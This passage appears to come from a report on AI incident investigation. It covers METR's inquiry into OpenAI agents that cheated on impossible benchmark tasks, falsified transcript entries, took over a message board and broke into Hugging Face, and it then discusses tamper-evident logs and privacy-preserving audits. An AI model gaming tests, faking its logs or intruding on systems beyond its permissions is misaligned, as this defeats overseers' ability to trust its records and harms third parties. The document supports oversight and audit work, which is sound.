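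### The terms of access

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the incident. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

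OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards and response, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to request datasets, and could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not test whether the same model would do it again in a slightly different situation.

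OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. At the top of the public report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

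METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, spending about $400,000 in credits over the six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The model made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. In its October proposal, METR asked for 400 million tokens a minute.

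If the average transcript contained five million tokens, the increase in rate would cut the time for a single scan of 1,300 transcripts from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 16 minutes. The team scanned the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed entries from the agents' message board. When the investigators asked for more, they received roughly 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a file of 1.2 million entries. Many of these entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to just over 70,000 messages and files. The team warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

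OpenAI had found these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, but their access was still indirect because OpenAI had chosen which transcripts they saw.

On its second visit, on 5 and 6 August, METR tested how much OpenAI had missed when it selected transcripts for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the dataset for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

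OpenAI invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time the search was simple and the investigators knew how it worked. It returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The search was similar to one METR had proposed, which made the access hybrid. The new set overlapped with the old one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

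After the second visit, the team still did not know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once it had almost all the transcripts, it could see which agents had written and read a message, and could piece together projects in which hundreds of agents divided up the work. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of one project, was the name of an agent that assigned tasks to many others.

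The most serious discovery was that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed this, so the team wrote a new one to detect tampering. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, METR would probably have published without knowing about the false entries.

### Tracing 100 messages

METR repeated its completeness test on the larger dataset. It drew another 100 messages at random, and AI agents searched the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six others they found only the likely author, mostly because the transcript ended early or was missing that part of the run. They could not find an author for the remaining message.

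METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they are based on a sample of 100 messages. The author was found for 99 of them (95% confidence interval about 94.5% to almost 100%), and the action behind the message was found for 93 (about 86% to 97%). Even 86% is far above the 30% in the earlier dataset.

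The test was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Someone with only the transcripts could not have noticed that one was missing. An auditor could check the lamp shop's refund agent the same way by picking 100 refunds from the payment company's records and asking the shop for the matching traces.

However, the test could reveal a missing agent only if that agent had posted on the main board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the internal service. METR found this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

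The board may also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thinks significant changes are unlikely. It could not rule them out because it had no transcripts from the final days before the copy.

### Missing times, missing segments and false entries

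The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not restore these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They did this by finding points where an agent had learned the real time, for example from a website's response, and spacing the actions between two such points evenly.

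To check the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The known times tended to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

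Errors of this kind can change the account of what happened. At least three agents appear to have falsified an entry before the agent that shared the technique with the others did. They may have discovered the technique independently, but METR notes that the estimated times could be wrong.

Most transcripts were also missing segments. Sometimes an agent's isolated computing environment reset to an earlier state, and the transcript lost the activity since that point. METR estimates that this removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its own messages. Other transcripts stopped before the agent had finished.

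At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that did not match what had happened. An entry might show a different command from the one the system had run, or an invented result. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, and seemed to be tests of the technique.

The agents' reasoning showed why they wanted it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

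METR found no evidence that the agents had managed to change existing transcript entries, and only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. It found no attempts to falsify the chain of thought, so investigators could still read the reasoning behind the tests. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the scan missed some cases that the team knew about. METR could not exclude subtler falsification, but it argues that agents able to do this perfectly would probably have left some half-successful attempts, and it found none.

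OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, states that none of the manipulation OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record, or OpenAI meant only that nobody had altered entries after they were written. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

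### What Hugging Face's logs added

Hugging Face detected the attack from its own security telemetry. A language model helped separate real warnings from routine noise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI, and OpenAI turned them off for the investigation.

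While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over, without having to ask the developer for them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which matches these logs with records from its platform. The combined record runs from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face's own logs were the best evidence of the damage. They showed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test or a related one, and had read some operational data about search queries. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach.

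The logs were less useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Either motive could explain the break-in, so investigators could not determine the motive from the agents' actions alone.

### What OpenAI's report added

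OpenAI covered the period from May to late July, including events that METR could not investigate. Its most important addition was an account of missed warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

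The agents' activity then caused the service to fail on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

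OpenAI already had the evidence, as Anthropic did in the case of the false police tip. Its staff had even read some of it, but that did not lead them to stop the tests. An outside auditor with full access to the logs in June might have judged the alert differently, but would also have needed a way to make OpenAI act on it.

OpenAI also searched the chains of thought from the research model's past training and test runs, and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply over one training run. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which supports METR's view that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. The training findings are harder to assess, because METR was not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose.

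OpenAI published less of the evidence than Hugging Face did. In July, OpenAI listed seven bullet points, while Hugging Face released a 23-page report (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). OpenAI's full report, published a month later, still left out the exact prompt and contained no code or genuine messages from the board, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR gave a partial account of the prompt, reporting that it instructed agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

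### Were the investigators on too short a leash?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure may matter more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that commercial secrets justify tight limits on outsiders' access, since the nuclear and aviation industries also have intellectual property and still allow it.

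A commenter under METR's post on the forum LessWrong went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material, set the questions and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Other commenters objected that the team could not run the main model and had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

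METR accepts part of this criticism. As in the *Frontier Risk Report*, its need for good relations with AI companies affected its drafting and redaction decisions. Its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents also affected them. METR stands by its conclusions on the seven questions and says OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and data. OpenAI calls the collaboration an important precedent and says it will use the experience to better support future investigations.

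The narrow scope is the most damaging of these limits, because transcripts from one week cannot show what happened in the next. The redactions seem less serious, because METR said that nothing else important was missing. As for time, OpenAI did respond when METR showed that the dataset was incomplete. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and it had turned down METR's first proposal for a broader dataset, sent on 3 August, because assembling one would take too long. METR had said it would continue with the existing data if it could describe the gaps.

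### What the investigators still lacked

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out the information that investigators need to find the cause of an incident. They group it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. METR and Redwood had much of it, with some important exceptions:

| Information | What METR and Redwood had |
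|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents | Enough to describe them |
| Written reasoning | The raw text, with limits on publication |
| Actions and results | Most of them, including some false entries |
| Time of each action | Estimates |
| System documentation and records of changes | Explanations from staff, with training out of scope |
| Access to the models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
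| State of the tools | A later copy of the message board |

The public rarely learns this much about an incident. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an attacker use a malicious email to extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Public advisories described the flaw but omitted the logs and reasoning needed to establish why Copilot would comply with the email. METR, by contrast, could quote agents explaining why they had joined the Hugging Face attack. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, so the agents' explanations are strong evidence of motive but not proof.

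Their list has no separate entry for messages between agents, which were essential here. A single transcript might show an agent running a puzzling experiment that was likely to ruin its own task. Investigators could see only from the board that another agent had asked it to do so to help the group. Investigating an incident with many agents therefore requires a record of who sent each message and who read it, and METR had to reconstruct much of this itself.

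Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into errors in the agent's reasoning or actions, conditions in its surroundings, and features of the system such as its training. METR had good evidence about the agents' decisions and about surroundings such as the impossible tasks and the message board, but little about training. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation with the access it wanted could take weeks or months.

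OpenAI's own review is therefore the main source on how training contributed to the incident. Under its November agreement, METR gets records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which may help explain how such behaviour develops. But on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack, and it has not said that outsiders will be able to test the model.

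## How can a reader tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

Anyone who relies on a log needs to know whether the system recorded everything, whether it did so accurately, and whether anyone has changed the record since. Suppose the lamp shop's log has no entry for a €25 refund. The agent's software may never have written one, or an employee may have deleted it later. If the entry exists but gives the wrong amount, the software may have recorded it wrongly or someone may have edited it afterward. Cryptography is very good at exposing later deletions and edits, but it does almost nothing to reveal that an entry was missing or false from the start.

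### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. Because each fingerprint is used to compute the next, changing one entry changes its own fingerprint and every later one. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

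A toy hash function makes the arithmetic visible. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last two digits, starting from 11. A log of three refunds, for €40, €25 and €60, then has these fingerprints:

- h(1): 7 × 11 + 40 = 117, which gives 17
- h(2): 7 × 17 + 25 = 144, which gives 44
- h(3): 7 × 44 + 60 = 368, which gives 68

If someone changes the first refund to €90, the correct fingerprints become 67, 94 and 18. A verifier recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first entry that does not match its stored fingerprint.

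The toy function is too weak for real use, since changing €40 to €140 would leave the last two digits the same. Most of the systems for agents use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Even with a strong function, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain. A reader can detect this only by comparing the log with a fingerprint that somebody else has kept:

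| What happens to the log | Stored fingerprints | Chain on its own | Comparison with the last fingerprint and entry count lodged outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17, 44, 68 | Valid | Match |
| Someone changes refund 1 to €90 | 17, 44, 68 | Fails at entry 1 | Recalculated chain ends in 18, not 68 |
| Someone changes refund 1 and recalculates the chain | 67, 94, 18 | Valid | 18 instead of 68 |
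| Someone deletes refund 3 | 17, 44 | Valid | Two entries instead of three |
| The software never logs refund 2 | 17, 79 | Valid | Match, because the outsider received 79 and a count of two |

The deletion of a log's last entry is easy to overlook because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that help design genomes, therefore accepts an entry count as well as a fingerprint.

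Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these protections on a log of 10,000 synthetic agent actions. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions, and the chain alone exposed every change except the one to the final entry, which has no entry after it. They also created "forks", two versions of a log that share a beginning and then diverge, which a company could use to show different readers different histories. The chain alone never exposed a fork, because each version is valid by itself. Comparing the logs with fingerprints stored externally exposed every fork.

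Checking a long chain means recalculating every entry's fingerprint. Many systems therefore use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) adopts this structure because it allows short proofs. Showing that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints.

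### Signatures, storage and outside anchoring

Software can also sign each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An agent without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, keeps its keys and its log off the agent's machine. This protects the log from the agent, but the shop could still sign a rewritten log with its own key.

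Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's own systems.

Anchoring reduces how much a reader has to trust the log's custodian. The custodian regularly sends the log's latest fingerprint to a third party, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but comparing the log with it later can confirm that the entries existed by that time and haven't changed since. Entries made after the latest anchor have no such protection, so a custodian that sends a fingerprint every hour could still rewrite up to an hour of its log.

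The choice of outsider depends on who might disagree. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a chain in unalterable storage is enough for a company's internal audit, and that a timestamping service suits parties who have agreed on one in advance. They reserve public blockchains for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on whom to trust. However, they did not test the cheaper options against their own. The choice can also matter legally in the European Union, where the law presumes that records with officially qualified timestamps are intact. For this reason, *Mandato* (2026) includes plans to use them in its system for checking agents' actions against signed instructions.

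An outsider who holds only a fingerprint of a log cannot restore the log if the custodian loses or destroys it. The custodian can delete old customer data without breaking the chain. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers fingerprints of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so a reader can still verify that each decision was made, and what its outcome was, after the content is deleted.

Most of these methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents and to Schneier and Kelsey's method for protecting entries written before an intruder takes over a machine.

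### Why a valid chain can contain false entries

The software that passes messages between a model and its tools, often called a harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness falsify its log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. A chain would probably not have exposed the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts either, since METR found no sign that anyone had changed existing entries.

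Gaps also appear without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness refused the request but recorded neither the request nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and all 19 logs looked orderly. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

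Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect alterations to a log. Dai and colleagues had 20 people read logs, some of which contained a single careful alteration, and three people judged each log. By majority vote, the readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

Some descriptions of tamper-evident systems obscure this limit. *Mandato* says that an auditor with the log and its timestamped checkpoints can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. That can be true of decisions the system recorded, but an action that reached a tool by another route would leave no entry to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that their own system does not attempt to prove completeness.

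### Recording outside the agent's reach

Logging software often runs inside the agent's own process. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger of this kind, designed so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for debugging, because a monitoring fault does not take down the service. However, it also lets the agent act without leaving a record, which is a problem for accountability.

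An agent may also be able to access its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that in all four, the code that controls access to files had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. If malicious text takes control of such an agent, log files on the same machine may be exposed.

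A gateway between the agent and its tools is a safer place to record the agent's actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the tool call as the point where a system can check each attempted action. If the lamp shop's agent can reach the payment company only through a gateway, the gateway can record every refund, whatever the agent writes in its own log. The tool's owner can also keep a separate record, as the payment company does.

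According to CNCF's *OpenTelemetry Security Self Assessment*, the collectors that carry telemetry to storage can filter, change and sample it. A chain that starts after the collector therefore protects only what the collector passed on.

Dai and colleagues found that none of sixteen agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. So they built a second record outside the harness, which logged the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed. They then checked each record for entries missing from the other. In the lamp shop, if the payment company lists refunds of €40, €25 and €60 but the shop's log lacks the €25 one, the log is incomplete. A refund that appears only in the shop's log may never have happened.

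In 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules in advance, this method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. On the 84 unaltered logs, it flagged only genuine omissions by SWE-agent.

Messages alone are not enough for such a comparison. In another experiment, the researchers changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. An adversary can also exploit gaps in the method. An AI model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 false entries past the original comparison. The researchers repaired a stricter version after the first 50 attempts, and it then caught all of the next 50.

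The second record must also be outside the custodian's control, since a custodian who controlled both records could alter them to match. Dai and colleagues obtained the model vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched their second record exactly. Many vendors delete such copies after about 30 days, so an auditor would have to compare them soon after the event. The experiments covered only tasks of up to seven minutes. An action that avoids every recording point would still leave no trace.

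### Why one trace in 1,024 is not enough

Many tracing systems deliberately discard most of their records. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google used to find slow or faulty services. Its first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. When Google traced every request on a web search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer. Tracing one request in 16 did not measurably slow responses. Google's engineers lost little by sampling, because any important pattern in a busy service would recur thousands of times.

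At Dapper's original sampling rate, the trace of a wrong refund that happens only once has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being kept, or about 0.1%. For n independent events in separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ, which is about 50% for 700 events and reaches 95% at about 3,070. Dapper keeps or discards each trace as a whole, so if an agent made 700 wrong payments in a single run recorded as one trace, the chance of keeping any record of them would still be about 0.1%.

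Sampling also makes deletions harder to detect, because a reader cannot tell whether the sampler or a person removed a missing trace. Dapper's second round of sampling converts each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below a set threshold. An auditor who obtained the identifiers from another source, such as the payment company, could repeat the calculation to work out which traces the shop should have, then check whether any are missing.

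By 2010, Google was introducing adaptive sampling, which keeps a larger share of traces from services with little traffic. A small company could keep every trace. The delay from tracing, which led Google to sample, matters much less for agents because a model often takes seconds to respond. If storage is still a problem, a deployer could keep a full record of payments, deletions and outgoing messages and sample the rest.

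### The evidence that particular claims need

Companies usually present a log to outsiders as support for a claim, such as that a person approves every payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records an auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging but does not settle these points.

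Common claims need quite different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one in the documentation | Run records that identify the model, tool descriptions and controls, and match the versions in force | That the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | A two-way match between the agent's log and an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action bypassed both records |
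| A person approves every external transmission | A user's approval, recorded by a separate authorisation server, that was valid at the time and covers the details of the action | What the person understood |
| The agent follows a given policy | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that depend on meaning, such as not revealing someone's identity |
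| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | A chain and signatures checked against keys and a fingerprint held by another party, plus an independent record | That nobody could ever tamper with the log, or that no event escaped both records |

Zhao and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, each of which needed prior approval for its recipient and attachment. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

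For one email, all three logs agree, so the email complied with the policy. For another, the agent recorded a confirmation in its own chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval. This one email contradicts the claim that the agent complied all month. The server's log is missing for the hour when a third email was sent, so the auditor cannot decide whether that email complied. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the missing log may have contained an approval.

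In the last example, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent had had its own account, there would be less doubt about who sent it.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a signed, chained log cannot establish completeness by itself. If an agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both, its log is the same whether or not it also sent an unapproved email that it didn't log. The signatures and any fingerprint lodged outside are the same too. An auditor who sees only that log can therefore only call the claim that all the emails were approved undecidable. With the gateway's log, the auditor could distinguish the two cases.

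The proof assumes that the gateway is accurate and that the people being audited cannot control it. It also shows that refuting a claim can be much easier than supporting it, because one unapproved email would refute the firm's claim, while supporting it requires evidence about every email. The email case is a teaching example, and nobody has yet tested the full method on a working agent.

Some guidance on logs does not require an independent record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns tamper-evidence and log protection to deployers, although a deployer may have a reason to alter the log. In contrast, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

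### Is a tamper-evident log worth the cost?

Chaining and signing log entries takes very little extra time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that their own tool, which checks each action against a policy before the action runs and writes a signed, chained record, adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. By comparison, a model's response usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

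Based on figures from Bindschaedler and colleagues, an organization with 100,000 log entries a month would need about five seconds of computing time and 51 megabytes of storage. Recording a fingerprint after every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or nearly $6,900 on Ethereum's main network. These prices assume particular fees, which fluctuate.

The second record costs more. Dai and colleagues stored theirs in a form that took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. A deployer may also have to run a gateway and protect another copy of its customers' data. To address concerns about cost and privacy, Nian and colleagues suggest that companies record selectively and keep fingerprints of sensitive content instead of the content itself.

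Tamper-evident logging adds expense and, as Zhao and colleagues proved, cannot show that a log is complete. A company that can afford only one protection should therefore usually start with an independent record. But when two records disagree, an auditor cannot tell from them alone which one has been altered. If the lamp shop had lodged fingerprints of its log with an outsider, the auditor could at least establish whether the shop had changed its log after the event. Having both protections would cost the shop little, because the payment company already keeps its own list of refunds.

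## How can logs be shared without exposing users and trade secrets?

An auditor can find an entry missing from the lamp shop's log by comparing the full log with the payment company's list of refunds, but the auditor can then also read everything customers wrote to the shop. Several techniques let a requester answer a question about the log while seeing less of its other contents. A vendor that offers zero data retention avoids the problem only because it has almost nothing to share.

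### What a transcript can expose

Transcripts contain personal data about users and about people who have never used the system. In a filing in its copyright dispute with news publishers, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of what people share with ChatGPT, including personal finances, intimate letters to partners and questions about immigration status. Such a letter can put the partner's personal data in the log, even though the partner may never have agreed to the company's terms.

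The filing also mentions trading strategies and investigative journalism, which a business would want to keep secret. Agents can expose more of this material than chatbots do, because a tool may put a whole contract or a folder of source code in the transcript. In the lamp shop, the agent's instructions might allow refunds below €50 without a photograph of the damage, and a fraudster who read them could exploit that rule.

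Tool calls can contain passwords and access tokens, which let whoever holds them use an account. A company can cancel a leaked password within minutes, but it can't make a leaked medical history private again.

The developer's hidden instructions to the model, the chain of thought and the scores from safety filters all reveal the developer's methods. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with access to safety classifiers could learn how to get around them, and that attackers would benefit if this knowledge leaked. A log showing which requests a filter blocked, and which similar ones it let through, could reveal some of the same weaknesses.

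### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification software usually removes names, contact details and account numbers, but the remaining details can still identify someone when combined. Suppose the customer's email says that the lamp was a retirement present for the only pharmacist in a particular village. Deleting the customer's name leaves the pharmacist identifiable, and anyone who knows the pharmacist could probably work out who sent the email.

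In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. New York Times reporters identified one woman in Georgia from her searches about her town and people with her surname.

Some text is also sensitive even if nobody can tell who wrote it. For example, a competitor can copy a trading strategy without knowing whose it was. OpenAI points out in its filing that its de-identification process was not designed to remove private content that identifies no one.

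### Sharing less of the text

A redacted extract, in which the custodian selects transcripts and removes the sensitive parts, gives the requester the most text to take away. The method of redaction affects what the requester can learn. If a shop replaces a customer's name with "Customer A" everywhere, an auditor can see that one person received forty refunds, which blacking out every name would hide. The custodian loses control of the extract once the requester has it. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that confidentiality agreements are almost impossible to enforce after someone has the information.

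In a reading room, the requester can see more data but take less of it away. OpenMined describes the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers enter without electronic devices and analyse sensitive data on a secure computer. They leave without their results, but if a review approves the project, an employee runs their code and sends them the output.

Reading rooms can be hard to work in. OpenAI set one up in San Francisco where the publishers suing it could search its training data on laptops it provided. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the publishers had asked for the change that wiped the folders on a temporary drive, and they only needed to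 run their searches again.

To discourage snooping, the custodian of a reading room can also record which files each visitor opens, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

A third technique lets an auditor analyze a log without seeing the real records. With OpenMined's PySyft software, the custodian loads the real log onto a server along with a fake one that has the same structure. The auditor downloads the fake log, writes code that works on it and submits that code. The custodian reads the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real log. The auditor receives only the result.

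This method gives the auditor more freedom than a fixed menu of queries, but the custodian can still refuse to run the code. It also needs a reviewer who can spot a leak, since code that returns "the longest message in the log" would return a customer's text. A fake log may also lack the oddities of the real one. If the shop's old refund tool had a different name, code written for the fake log could miss every refund made with that tool.

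Comparing two companies' logs is harder, because the companies may not want to give each other their records. OpenMined proposes a secure enclave, a chip with a private key built in at manufacture. Each company encrypts its data so that only that chip can read it. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the software it is running, so the companies can check what will happen to their data before they send it. The shop and the payment company could use an enclave to list the refunds that appear in only one of their logs, without showing each other the rest. They would have to trust the chip's design instead of a human intermediary.

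Summaries of grouped conversations reveal even less. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few users, because describing a group with only one user would mean describing that person's conversation. A large group's description can still reveal a secret if all its users work for one company and are discussing a merger.

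### Counts with added noise

Two exact counts can expose a user even though they contain no text from the logs. Suppose a company reports that 600 users asked about a certain disease. One user closes their account, and the next report gives 599. Anyone who knows about the closed account can infer that its owner asked about the disease.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count. For a count to which each user contributes at most one, the custodian draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

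f(x) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

The custodian chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. Adding or removing one user changes the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε = 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.105, so an observer learns very little about whether a given user is in the count.

The probability that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). To find the range that covers 95% of cases, set this to 0.05:

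t = ln(20)/ε ≈ 3.0/0.1 = 30

A true count of 600 would therefore produce an answer between about 570 and 630 in 95% of cases. The noise is the same size whatever the count, so it matters more for small ones:

| True count | Answer in 95% of cases | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 570 to 630 | Up to 5% |
| 50 | 20 to 80 | Up to 60% |
| 1 | −29 to 31 | Up to 3,000% |

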